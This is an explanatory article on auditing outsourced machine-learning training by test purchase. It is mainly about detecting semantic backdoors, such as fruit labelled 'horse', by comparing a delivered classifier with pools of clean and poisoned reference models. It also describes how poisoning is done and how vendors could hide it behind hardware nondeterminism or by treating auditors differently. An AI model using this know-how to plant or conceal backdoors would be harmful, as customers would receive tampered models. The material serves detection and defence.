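# Mystery-shopping audits of companies that train machine-learning models

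## What the authority orders and what it must know

In a mystery-shopping audit of a model-training company, a public authority such as a consumer-protection body poses as an ordinary customer, orders a machine-learning model, and examines the delivered model for signs that the company departed from the order. The authority's order is called a test purchase, and the company that fills it is the vendor. Berta, Danner and colleagues at the University of Szeged in Hungary developed the method for image classifiers in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2025). They were mainly concerned with vendors that teach the model a hidden behaviour alongside the task the customer paid for.

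### Outsourced training

A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and assigns it to one class on a fixed list. Its answers depend on its weights, the millions of numbers inside it, and training is the procedure that sets them. Training starts from random weights, runs labelled examples through the model, scores the errors with a formula (the loss), adjusts the weights a little to bring the loss down, and repeats this for many passes over the data. Written out, it searches for the weights θ that minimise

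Σ ℓ(f(x, θ), y), summed over all examples (x, y) in D,

where D is the training data, x an image, y its correct label, f(x, θ) the model's answer and ℓ the loss.

Training a machine-learning model well takes hardware and skill, and many firms are short of both. As early as 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg wrote in *BadNets* that training can take weeks of computation on many processors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, expect customers to use platforms such as Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft Azure as much for their expertise as for their hardware.

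The customer sends the vendor data and a recipe. The recipe specifies everything about the training except the data: the architecture (the number, size and kind of layers), the loss, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the schedule on which that rule changes, and the number of passes through the data. The vendor returns a trained model. Two runs of the same recipe on the same data still give somewhat different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the random seed fixes those choices.

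An order can be detailed enough to leave the vendor little to decide. One example is the Szeged recipe for a plain classifier of CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including horses, ships, frogs and trucks. The recipe specifies ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained by stochastic gradient descent in batches of 100 images for at most 100 passes through the data. The step size starts at 0.1 and declines along a cosine curve.

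In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, the customer tests the delivered model on labelled images it has kept back and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a target. The target may come from experience, from a simpler model the customer trained in-house, or from the contract. The customer doesn't see the training, so a dishonest vendor can add its own training examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or even write weights by hand, as long as the model has the architecture ordered and reaches the target accuracy.

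### Backdoors that an accuracy test misses

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the trainer puts into a model and that appears only on inputs the trainer chooses. For example, a vendor could mix pictures of fruit and vegetables into the customer's ten-class data and label them all "horse". Berta and colleagues built such a model, using images from a sister collection, CIFAR-100. In their notation, the vendor trains on D ∪ B instead of the customer's data D, where every item in B carries the same target label. The result is a poisoned model, while a clean model is one that the vendor trained as ordered.

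A clean ten-class model has no output for "none of these". It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and reports the class with the highest probability. A pear therefore always gets some label. A clean model labels it "horse" no more often than chance, while the poisoned model nearly always does. The usual measure of this effect is the attack success rate, the share of backdoor inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. It averaged 90 percent for the poisoned CIFAR-10 models under ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 94 percent across all the models, and the poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones.

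Mistaking fruit for a horse is harmless, but the group also built a face recogniser for 100 people and poisoned versions of it with photographs of a stranger. The attack success rate on those versions averaged 96 percent. A door lock that relied on such a model would let the stranger in.

The better-known backdoors instead respond to a pattern, or trigger, added to the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as causing a model to misclassify inputs that contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign detector that read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on signs without the note fell by less than one percentage point. To use such a backdoor, someone has to get the pattern into the picture. A natural kind of input sets off a semantic backdoor, with no added pattern. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*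 (2018), which concerns models that many participants train jointly, gives the example of a model that classifies green cars as birds, without the attacker altering the car or the photograph.

Usage of the term "semantic backdoor" varies a little. It can refer to rare inputs that still belong to the model's task, such as green cars. The Szeged group uses it for a natural kind of input outside the task, such as fruit for a classifier of animals and vehicles. The mystery-shopping audit uses the term in this narrower sense.

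An accuracy test misses both sorts because the customer draws the test images from the same source as the training images. The test images contain no sticky notes or fruit, and a test set ten times the size would contain none either. Even a trigger that does appear in ordinary data barely affects the accuracy score. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* counts 30 green cars among the tens of thousands of images in the CIFAR data, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

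Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point with the example of a bank. The bank hires a vendor, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It tests the delivered model on held-out applications and finds that it is as accurate as promised. Such random spot checks reveal little about applications that are rare in the data. Snoogle could exploit those rare cases, but it can do more harm by building the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the amount, secures approval. The bank's accuracy figures would stay good, and Snoogle could sell rejected applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

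The customer would struggle to find a semantic backdoor by searching for it. Good detectors exist for small, fixed triggers such as a sticky note, but a semantic trigger has no fixed pattern to look for. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, finds that simple input filtering and patch removal often fail against triggers that look like natural data. Nor can the customer test every kind of picture unrelated to the task, because the possible triggers are endless; Berta and colleagues mention landmarks, vegetation and styles of clothing. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses hats as the trigger in a photograph classifier and argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature of the images. On that view, some backdoors arise without any tampering.

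### The audit in five steps

The Szeged audit avoids this problem by comparing the delivered model with models that the same order should have produced, instead of looking for the trigger first.

The authority first picks a dataset and writes the training recipe. It can choose both to suit the test because nobody will use the resulting model. The group advises ordering adversarial training, which trains the model on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors, so that it learns to resist small changes. In the group's most demanding CIFAR-10 recipe, the algorithm may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255 and takes ten steps to find the worst alteration within that limit. Training lasts for the equivalent of 400 passes, with a million synthetic images added to the real ones. NIST notes that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces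 accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. The authority accepts these drawbacks because clean and poisoned models are generally easier to tell apart when both have been trained this way.

Next, the authority trains a reference pool on machines it trusts. In most experiments, the pool consisted of 14 clean models, which differed only in their random seeds, and 14 poisoned models, which contained backdoors the authority chose. The authority then uses a model distance, which measures how differently two models respond to the same inputs, to set a threshold between the two groups where Youden's J is highest. J is the share of poisoned models the test catches plus the share of clean models it clears, minus 1, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

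The authority places the order only after this, through a subcontractor or some other cover, with the same data and recipe. The vendor trains the model on its own equipment and delivers it, with or without fruit in the "horse" class. Finally, the authority measures the distance from the delivered model to each clean reference model and takes the median. The audit classifies the model as clean if the median is at or below the threshold and as poisoned if it is above.

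Berta and colleagues simulated both the vendor and the authority. They trained the models on both sides and gave the vendor backdoors that the authority did not know about. Their results therefore show how well the comparison works when the audit's five conditions hold, but not whether a regulator could create those conditions.

### What has to be true for the comparison to work

**The authority supplies all the data.** A reference model is a fair comparison only if it was trained on the data that the vendor's model should have been trained on. If the vendor adds data that the authority does not hold, even an honest vendor's model will differ from the reference pool, and the authority cannot build a better pool. The group says its framework does not suit services that rely on the vendor's private data.

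*Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, Xu and Chen, 2023) describes vendors that collect the data, train the model and release only the model. Such services are common. A customer might pay for a classifier of shop reviews from a particular city and be unable to tell whether it was trained on any reviews from that city. The paper proposes a way to infer whether a given source is in the hidden data. The inspector trains a stand-in model on other data, learns how a model's internal outputs differ between sources it was and was not trained on, and looks for the same difference in the delivered model. On film reviews, with each film as a source, the best accuracy was 87 percent with 102 films and 83 percent with 374, against 50 percent for guessing. This helps a customer who suspects that the vendor left something out, but it does not reveal what else the vendor put in. It also assumes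 that the company training the model is honest, which is what a test purchase is meant to check.

**The authority knows the recipe.** The authority can dictate the full recipe when it rents virtual machines as a customer and chooses the software settings itself. A more automated service makes many of those choices for the customer. For that case, Berta and colleagues assume that the authority can learn the recipe "through other channels", but they do not say which. If the authority has the wrong recipe, its clean reference models represent a different product, and honest vendors' models will be far from them. Loosening the threshold to spare those vendors also lets poisoned models through.

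The authority does not need the vendor's random seed, and a test purchase requires nothing from the vendor beyond the ordinary service. Schemes that check a training run by repeating parts of it require much more. In *OVIG* (2026), one such scheme, the customer publishes the starting weights, the data, the number of steps and enough detail about batch order, randomness and numerical settings for an auditor to replay the computation, and the vendor must commit to evidence from the run.

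The authority needs its own machines, or at least machines it trusts. If it rented computing power for the reference pool from the vendor under test, the vendor could tamper with the supposedly clean models in the same way, and the poisoned delivery would then look normal. The group estimates that an independent pool costs roughly 100 times as much as training a single model, and the authority also needs staff who can design it. The authority can spread the cost over many purchases as long as the test task stays secret.

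**The authority gets enough access to the delivered model.** Black-box access means seeing only a model's answers, and white-box access means seeing its weights as well. Black-box access is enough for the crudest distance the group tried, which counts how often two models give different labels. The distance that worked best overall compares logits, which a vendor's interface may not return. Two of the five sets of test inputs require the weights, because an algorithm builds them from the delivered model's gradients (how its output changes as the input changes). One of these two is the set the group recommends against a vendor that is trying to hide its backdoor. An authority with less access can still run a cruder audit.

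*ExclaveFL* (2024) is more pessimistic and holds that nobody can verify claims about how a model was trained if the model can only be queried through an interface. That seems right if verification means proof. Unlike the usual outsider, though, the authority in a test purchase supplied the data and can itself train the model it should have received, so the answers alone can count as statistical evidence.

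A test purchase works only if the vendor does not recognise the authority as the buyer. Berta and colleagues concede that a vendor that suspects a test purchase can leave the backdoor out. The delivered model will then rightly pass, and the authority will learn nothing about what other customers receive. Open audits have a similar problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a regulator that sends questions to a company's prediction service, and a company that alters its answers to the regulator without changing the deployed model. Its remedy is to hide the real audit questions in a larger batch. A test purchase has to hide the whole order among those of other customers, which raises questions of cover and legal power that Berta and colleagues discuss only briefly.

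### Other ways of not training as claimed

Vendors rarely plant backdoors, but they may also depart from the recipe for more ordinary reasons, mainly to save money. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) lists several reasons besides a backdoor for misreporting a training run. A vendor may want to hide that it used extra data, perhaps because the data was copyrighted or unvetted. It may also have trained on less data than promised to save computation, or started from the weights of an earlier run instead of from scratch. In the ten-class example, the vendor might stop after 40 passes when the order specified 100, or briefly retrain an old animal classifier.

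A vendor hired to adapt a large existing model can start from a cheaper base model than the one in the contract. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that customers of such services supply data and settings but have no evidence that the delivered model came from the work they paid for. A similar substitution happens after training, when a company sells access to one model but answers requests with another. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), the substitute is typically an older release, a smaller model from the same family or a model from another family, and a company that uses it for only a small share of requests saves money while most answers still come from the advertised model.

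A vendor can also skip a safeguard. Adversarial training is an obvious candidate because, with ten search steps per batch, it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. A customer who tests only on unaltered photographs would not notice the omission, and the model might even score slightly higher. Departures can also be accidental, as in *ExclaveFL*'s example of a data supplier that omits or misconfigures a step in preparing the data.

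Each of these affects the distance test to the extent that it changes how the model behaves, but the test gives a single number whatever the cause. A model trained with fruit in its "horse" class and a model whose training stopped at pass 40 can both exceed the threshold. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that short training or carelessness could easily produce a false positive, but reply that such practices also hurt customers, so catching them is not necessarily a flaw. That is a good reply if the authority alleges that the customer did not get what it ordered, but not if it alleges that the company planted a backdoor, because the threshold separates clean models from poisoned ones only in a pool that contains no other kind of fault.

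Further checks can resolve some of the ambiguity. Testing a model's accuracy on altered images should reveal whether the vendor left out adversarial training. In the Szeged experiments, the best lead on a backdoor came from running a model in reverse to generate pictures it would classify as a horse, because the poisoned model's pictures looked like fruit.

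## Reference models in place of an exact rerun

The authority has the data and the recipe, so it could train a delivered model again on its own machines and compare the resulting weights with the vendor's. A match would show that the vendor did what it was told, but the weights would almost certainly differ even if the vendor was honest.

### Why honest runs differ

Some of the variation is deliberate, and the random seed controls it. In many recipes the seed also determines how the images are cropped or flipped. The authority could in principle ask the vendor for its seed and use the same one, but that is not enough for an exact rerun. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports an experiment on a rented Microsoft Azure machine in which the trained models still differed even though the starting weights and the sequence of batches were fixed.

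The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this by calculating 7 + 4 − 5 on a toy computer that keeps only one significant digit. If the computer adds 7 and 4 first, it rounds 11 to 10 and gets 5. If it starts with 4 − 5, it gets −1 and then 6, which is correct.

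Real processors keep many more digits, but they also do millions of additions, in an order that depends on the hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split a large calculation among many small computing units. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), different GPU types have different numbers and sizes of these units, so software divides the work differently on each. The software may also time several algorithms for the same layer, once each, and keep the fastest. Another program running on the machine at that moment can change which one it keeps. When Schlögl's group ran one trained classifier 33 times on the same data and the same GPU, the software used six different combinations of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

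One trained model, given the same input on 75 hardware set-ups, produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities. The differences were tiny and rarely changed the label. To show a change of label, Schlögl and colleagues used an image that was almost perfectly ambiguous to the model, which labelled it a shirt on two Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, and a coat on an AMD processor. Language models have the same problem, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the deviations can compound until even a short question gets different answers on different systems.

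These measurements concern a finished model answering questions. The effect is far larger in training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice with every source of randomness fixed. The two runs differed only in one first-layer weight, by the smallest amount the number format allows. After one pass through the data, the models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points, and after three passes by more than 10. Both models finished at about 90 percent accuracy.

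Models with equal accuracy could still label the same images differently. In a larger experiment with 100 runs for each source of randomness, two models trained from the same recipe disagreed on 10 to 11 percent of the test images on average. This share was almost the same whether the runs varied in their starting weights, the order of the data, the random changes to the images or only the rounding in the GPU's software library. Any disturbance that changed the weights, however slightly, grew to about the same size.

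Two models can have different weights and still do the same thing, because a network's neurons can change places without affecting what it computes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether this explains the difference in weights. They made a small change to one of two identical networks, trained both in exactly the same way, and then reordered the neurons to bring the two as close together as possible. If only the order differed, a blend of the two sets of weights should work about as well as either model. The blends did much worse, and reordering did not help. A better matching method might still succeed, but Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely and conclude that the two networks had learned different functions.

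The two groups disagree somewhat about when in training small differences make runs diverge. In Kwok's experiments, a change made only half a percent of the way through training had much less effect than the same change at the start. Summers and Dinneen found almost the full spread in accuracy even when they held everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes, but they left the randomness on from then on, while Kwok's group made a single change. A vendor's hardware can round differently from the authority's at every step, including the first, so the authority has to expect divergence whichever group is right.

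### The room this leaves a dishonest vendor

Software can remove some of the variation by fixing the order of operations. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) recomputed individual training steps with this setting on. They got exactly the same weights when they used the same GPU and software, but not when they switched to a different type of GPU. The setting also slows training. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15 percent, while *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small network took 0.48 seconds with the setting and 0.18 seconds without it. Without the setting, 1,000 repetitions of that training run on one machine produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

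An exact rerun therefore needs the vendor's seed, software, settings and type of chip. Some schemes get these with the vendor's cooperation and replay the training record step by step, but an ordinary customer would not normally ask for all this. Berta and colleagues assume that the vendor cannot promise exact reproducibility, or can only at a high cost.

This gives a dishonest vendor an excuse. Suppose it adds fruit to the "horse" class and the authority's rerun produces a different model. The vendor can blame its hardware, and the authority can't refute that from the weights alone, because an honest vendor's model would also have differed from the rerun.

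Suliman's group studied the same excuse in a setting where the checker can see more. A company claims to have trained on one set of data when it used another, and offers saved intermediate weights as evidence. It swaps the real examples in the record for others that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, and attributes the small mismatch to rounding. The checker has to decide how much mismatch to accept. A checker repeating its own steps on an RTX 4090 might see errors of about 10⁻⁸ and set its limit there. An honest company that had trained on a Tesla V100 could then fail, because errors between those two GPUs can reach 10⁻⁶.

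In that setting, the company had little room to cheat. When it had to replace every example in a batch, the known methods left errors at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones in most number formats. The errors sometimes came close to honest noise, but only when the company replaced a single example in 100 and used a low-precision format. However, the checker could examine each step separately, before the errors had time to grow. After a test purchase, the authority has only the finished model, in which honest differences have built up over the whole run. To judge that model, it needs to know how much honest models differ from one another, which it can find out by training several.

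### Building the reference pool

The 14 clean models in the Szeged pool differ only in their random seeds, and the spread among them serves as a proxy for the variation an honest vendor might produce.

Using only seeds for this has some support, even though the vendor's hardware and software will differ as well. Summers and Dinneen found that rounding and seeds caused about the same amount of variation, and that combining them added almost nothing. However, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites earlier work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 percent. Such a large change in one class is a problem for an audit that looks for a backdoor in one class. An authority could guard against it by training its clean models on several kinds of machine.

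Fourteen models may also miss the rare honest run that turns out badly. Coakley and Gundersen trained 100 models in each of 186 set-ups, varying only the seed, and criticise the usual practice of judging a method from three to ten runs. Their results are fairly reassuring for image classifiers. A statistical test found no clear departure from a bell curve in the models' accuracies in 16 of 28 image set-ups, and the departures in the rest were mostly mild. Models that forecast time series produced nearly three times as many unusually poor runs, so they would make a riskier test purchase. These figures describe only accuracy, and a model with normal accuracy can still give responses that differ unusually from those of other models.

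For each of the 14 poisoned models, the group picked a class at random and added images unrelated to the task. For the CIFAR-10 models, they used all the images in a randomly chosen group of related CIFAR-100 classes, such as fruit and vegetables. They also built a pool of models for Imagenette, ten classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet, adding images from another randomly chosen ImageNet class. Most poisoned models had a backdoor in only one class because the group expected this to change the model least and so be hardest to detect. When they poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the audit separated the two groups of models perfectly with four of the five sets of test inputs.

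The choice of images was random, except that for each attacked class the group excluded the outside category that a clean model was already most likely to put there. If the attacked class is "truck", for example, a clean model may well label a bus "truck" without tampering, so training it to do so would change very little. The authority would then have a model that it called poisoned but that behaved like a clean one, and this would distort the threshold. Clean models assign many kinds of unrelated image to some classes and hardly any to others.

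Berta and colleagues' general rule is that the added images should not activate the attacked class in a clean model more than a random natural image would. The exclusion they used is looser, because it removes only the closest category. It seems to have been good enough on average, since clean models put the chosen backdoor images in the attacked class only about as often as expected by chance.

### The score and the threshold

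The authority reduces each model to one number. Write d(θ, θᵢ) for the distance between two models. The score of a model θ is

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over all clean reference models θᵢ other than θ itself.

The exclusion matters when θ is one of the clean reference models. Its distance from itself is zero, and counting that would make the clean models look closer together than they are. Poisoned reference models have scores too, but they help only to set the threshold, and nobody measures the delivered model's distance from them.

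For any threshold ν, the audit calls a model clean if s(θ) ≤ ν and poisoned otherwise. A low threshold catches more backdoors and accuses more honest vendors. The authority settles the matter with Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

J is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1, so it runs from −1 to 1. An audit that called every model clean would catch none of the poisoned models and clear all the clean ones, so its J would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. In a market where 99 percent of vendors were honest, 99 percent of that audit's verdicts would be right, but its J would still be 0. This is the main advantage of J over accuracy. When the pool has equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, accuracy is (J + 1)/2.

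The following distances are invented to show the calculation. The authority has five clean models, C1 to C5, and five poisoned ones, P1 to P5. The last row is the vendor's model.

| Model | to C1 | to C2 | to C3 | to C4 | to C5 | Score (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | – | 10 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| C2 | 10 | – | 14 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| C3 | 12 | 14 | – | 14 | 22 | 14 |
| C4 | 12 | 12 | 14 | – | 18 | 13 |
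| C5 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 18 | – | 20 |
| P1 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 16 | 26 | 17 |
| P2 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 24 |
| P3 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 25 | 33 | 27 |
| P4 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 28 | 36 | 30 |
| P5 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 38 | 33 |
| Delivered | 19 | 21 | 24 | 20 | 31 | 21 |

No threshold separates the two halves, because the clean model C5 has a higher score than the poisoned model P1. A threshold of at least 14 but below 17 catches all five poisoned models and clears four of the five clean ones, so J = 1 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8. A threshold of at least 20 but below 24 clears all five clean models and misses P1, which also gives 0.8. Every other threshold gives a lower J. Berta and colleagues take the midpoint of the best interval and, if several are equally good, use the one with the highest midpoint. Their rule therefore sets the threshold at 22, and in a tie like this one it favours the vendor.

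The delivered model narrowly passes with a score of 21. Its average distance from the clean models is 23, mostly because it is so far from C5, but using the median keeps that one unusual reference model from dominating the score. The verdict still depends on C5, however. Without C5, the other clean models would score between 12 and 14, P1 would score 16.5, and the best threshold would be 15.25. The vendor's model would then score 20.5 and fail. With so small a pool, a single seed can determine whether a borderline vendor passes.

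J gives the two kinds of error equal weight, so an authority that worries more about accusing an honest company could use another measure to set the threshold. Berta and colleagues allow for this.

To test the method, they left out each of their 28 models in turn, set the threshold using the other 27, and classified the one left out. One mistake lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07, so a J of 0.86 means 26 correct verdicts out of 28. Because the sample is small, even 28 correct verdicts are compatible with a true J as low as 0.80, according to the group's calculation.

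### How many models are enough

To test whether a bigger pool would help, the group trained 36 more clean and 36 more poisoned Imagenette models, giving them 50 of each, all adversarially trained. They randomly set aside 10 of each as a fixed test set. From the remaining 80, they drew 500 random pools of each size, from 2 clean and 2 poisoned models up to 40 of each. They set a threshold with each pool, used it to classify the 20 test models, and averaged the 500 values of J for each size.

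Adding models noticeably improved the best results only while the pools were very small. This makes sense, because the pool is needed only to locate the middle of the clean group and one cut-off. The average over 500 pools is a slightly flattering measure, though, because a real authority has only one pool, and the average does not show how badly an unlucky pool of 14 + 14 might perform. At 40 + 40, variation between pools cannot be measured, because only one such pool exists.

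A harder test had a similar result. The group mixed ordinary poisoned models with others trained to look clean, and compared pools of 28 with a pool of 180. With the best set of test inputs, J rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The larger pool took more than six times as much training, and most of the errors remained.

Earlier detectors needed far more models. Berta and colleagues describe two meta-classifiers, which are classifiers that take other models as inputs and learn from many labelled examples what distinguishes a poisoned model from a clean one. One learns a set of telltale inputs, the other analyses the structure of each network, and both used pools of more than 1,000 models. They have to learn which features of a model matter, whereas the Szeged method fixes the comparison in advance and learns only the threshold. However, the Szeged pool is valid for only one order, so the authority has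 to train a new pool if it changes the dataset or the recipe.

The group tried the first of these meta-classifiers, Universal Litmus Patterns, on the pool of 180, where it reached a J of 0.28. The comparison is not quite fair because the pool was much smaller than the method normally uses. The method also assumes that the backdoors it learns from have the same trigger as those it has to find, but the group deliberately made them different.

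### What the poisoned models add

An authority that trained only clean models could reject any delivery that scored higher than all of them. Their scores would give it some idea of how often it might accuse an honest vendor, but not of how many backdoors it was missing. Training poisoned models as well lets it estimate both. It can also compare several distance measures before placing the order and choose one that separates the clean models from the poisoned ones.

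The risk is that the authority's backdoors look nothing like the vendor's. In the experiments, the two sides used different categories of image but usually made their poisoned models in the same way, by adding a whole category to one class. A real vendor might add far fewer images or choose ones much closer to the task.

The exact category of outside image may matter less than one might expect. Berta and colleagues gave their poisoned models unrelated images that were not part of the backdoor, and in many cases the models tended to put these in the poisoned class too. For example, a model that had learned to call fruit a horse often became more likely to call other unfamiliar things horses. If this holds generally, a threshold set with one kind of outside image should also work for another.

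It helps less with a backdoor that changes the model only slightly. If the authority in the invented example had made cruder backdoors, and its poisoned models had scored 40 or more, any threshold from 20 to just under 40 would have separated the pool perfectly, and the midpoint rule would have chosen 30. A vendor's model with a score of 27 would then pass, although no clean reference model scored above 20. The authority could not have detected this problem from J, which would have been perfect on the pool.

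Berta and colleagues acknowledge that no set of experiments could cover every backdoor. An authority can prepare for fainter ones by making some of its own poisoned models with only a few added images. These would probably lower the threshold towards the clean models, so some honest vendors with unusual runs would fail.

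## Measuring how far the vendor's model is from the reference models

The threshold rule works with any measure of distance between models, but the authority needs one that responds strongly to a backdoor and weakly to a change of random seed. Berta and colleagues compare the models' outputs rather than their weights, because honest runs of the same recipe end with different weights. They run both models on the same collection of images, calculate a distance for each image and combine these distances into one number.

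Measuring the distance between two models requires choosing which images to use, how to compare the models' answers to the same image, and how to combine the results. The group tried five collections of images, five formulas for comparing answers and four ways of combining the results, which makes 100 possible distances.

### Choosing the images

The authority already has two of the collections: the training images and the test images it kept back. A third consists of noise images, in which every colour value is drawn at random.

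The authority has to make the other two collections from the model it is examining, which requires the model's weights. For the adversarial collection, an algorithm alters each test image to increase the model's error. It takes ten steps of at most 0.01 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total change can reach 0.1. That is about three times the largest change in the group's most demanding adversarial training, so even a model trained to resist small changes is tested on larger ones than it was trained on. For the inverted collection, a search algorithm creates artificial images designed to expose a backdoor.

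The test images can reveal the backdoor even though an accuracy test on the same images misses it. An accuracy test records only whether the highest-scoring class is the right one. The model also gives a score to every other class, and training it to call fruit "horse" can shift those scores on ordinary photographs of ships and frogs without changing which class scores highest. The authority needs clean models for comparison to see the shift.

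### Comparing two answers

The two models' class probabilities for an image are f¹ and f², and their logits are z¹ and z². The sums run over the classes i.

| Distance | Formula |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the models choose different classes, otherwise 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ f¹ᵢ log f²ᵢ |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Σ f¹ᵢ log(f¹ᵢ / f²ᵢ) |
| Cosine distance of probabilities | 1 − ⟨f¹, f²⟩ / (‖f¹‖ ‖f²‖) |
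| Cosine distance of logits | 1 − ⟨z¹, z²⟩ / (‖z¹‖ ‖z²‖) |

Cross-entropy is large when one model gives a class a high probability and the other gives it a low one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the cross-entropy minus the part due to the first model's own uncertainty, so a model's divergence from itself is zero.

The cosine distances treat each answer as an arrow and measure the angle between the two. ⟨z¹, z²⟩ means multiplying the two scores for each class and adding up the products, and ‖z¹‖ is the length of the first arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

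Here is an invented example with three classes. Two clean models and a poisoned one receive the same photograph of a horse.

| Model | Horse | Ship | Frog | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 6 | −2 | −3 | 99.95% |
| Clean B | 8 | −4 | −1 | 99.99% |
| Poisoned P | 14 | 8 | −8 | 99.75% |

For A and B, the products add up to 48 + 8 + 3 = 59. The arrows have lengths 7 and 9, so the distance is 1 − 59/63, or about 0.06. For A and P, the products add up to 84 − 16 + 24 = 92, the lengths are 7 and 18, and the distance is 1 − 92/126, or about 0.27. The poisoned model, P, is more than four times as far from A as the other clean model, B.

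The cosine distance between the models' probabilities would not reveal this. All three models give "horse" a probability close to 1, so that distance is below 0.00001 for both pairs, and the label distance is exactly 0. Converting logits into probabilities increases the lead of the top class and pushes the others towards zero, which hides the poisoned model's unusually high logit for "ship".

Cosine distance compares only the directions of the logit vectors, so doubling all of a model's logits makes it more confident but leaves its cosine distances unchanged. This is useful if honest runs differ in overall confidence. A drawback is that adding the same amount to every logit changes the angle between the vectors but not the probabilities. Still, Berta and colleagues found cosine distance the most reliable of the five formulas across their two main datasets.

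### Combining the distances

The distances for individual images can be combined by taking their average, median, maximum or standard deviation (how much they vary from image to image). The result is a single distance between two models. The audit's score also uses a median, but the authority takes that one later, once it has a distance to each clean reference model.

The standard deviation suits a backdoor in a single class because it reflects how unevenly the distances are spread across images. Suppose the authority uses 100 images, ten for each class. The vendor's model is 0.05 away from a clean reference model on 90 of them and 0.65 away on the ten for the poisoned class. The average distance is 0.11, the median 0.05, the maximum 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.18. An honest model that is 0.11 away on every image has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.

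In this example the median misses the backdoor because the poisoned class is only a tenth of the images. The maximum detects it but depends on a single image, and two honestly trained models may give very different answers on one strange image. The group found the standard deviation dependable overall, but it ignores any difference that is equally large on every image. It would therefore miss a departure from the recipe that shifted all the vendor's model's answers evenly.

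### Inverting the model

A classifier assigns a class to an image. Model inversion works backwards, searching for an image that produces a chosen response. Searching only for an image that the model calls "horse" may well find something like a horse, so the group's method looks for one that the model confidently calls "horse" but that is unlike the horses in the training data.

The search begins inside the network, at the layer just before the logits. At this point the model has reduced the image to a list of numbers, called its feature representation, from which the last layer calculates the logits. The authority picks a real training image of class y, a horse for example, and records its representation h. It then searches for another representation ĥ that minimises

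γ · cos(h, ĥ) − p(y | ĥ).

Here cos(h, ĥ) is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way, and p(y | ĥ) is the probability of "horse" that the last layer calculates from ĥ. The first term rewards a representation unlike the real horse's, and the second rewards confidence. The group set the weight γ to 0.1, which makes confidence matter more. Moving the cosine from 1 to −1 improves the result by only 0.2, while raising the probability from 0 to 1 improves it by 1.

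The outcome, h*, is only a list of numbers. In the second step, the authority looks for an image x whose representation h(x) is close to h* and which the model still calls a horse, by maximising

γ · cos(h(x), h*) + p(y | x).

The group used a small image-generating network and adjusted its weights over 1,000 steps, rather than changing the pixels directly, because images made this way look more realistic. If the model gave the intended class a probability below 0.5 for the finished image, the group discarded the image and started again from another training image. The group made ten images for each class.

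In one CIFAR-10 example, the group inverted an adversarially trained model whose "horse" class contained fruit and vegetables. The resulting images for "horse" looked like fruit, although the algorithm was given no pictures of fruit. The poisoned model had probably learned to label both horses and fruit as "horse", so a search that steered away from real horses found fruit. Clean reference models were not trained to label such images as horses, so their outputs differ sharply from the poisoned model's, which increases the measured distance.

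The fruit is only one example, and Berta and colleagues did not test how often a person looking at the inverted images could name the hidden category.

### Results for the two main datasets

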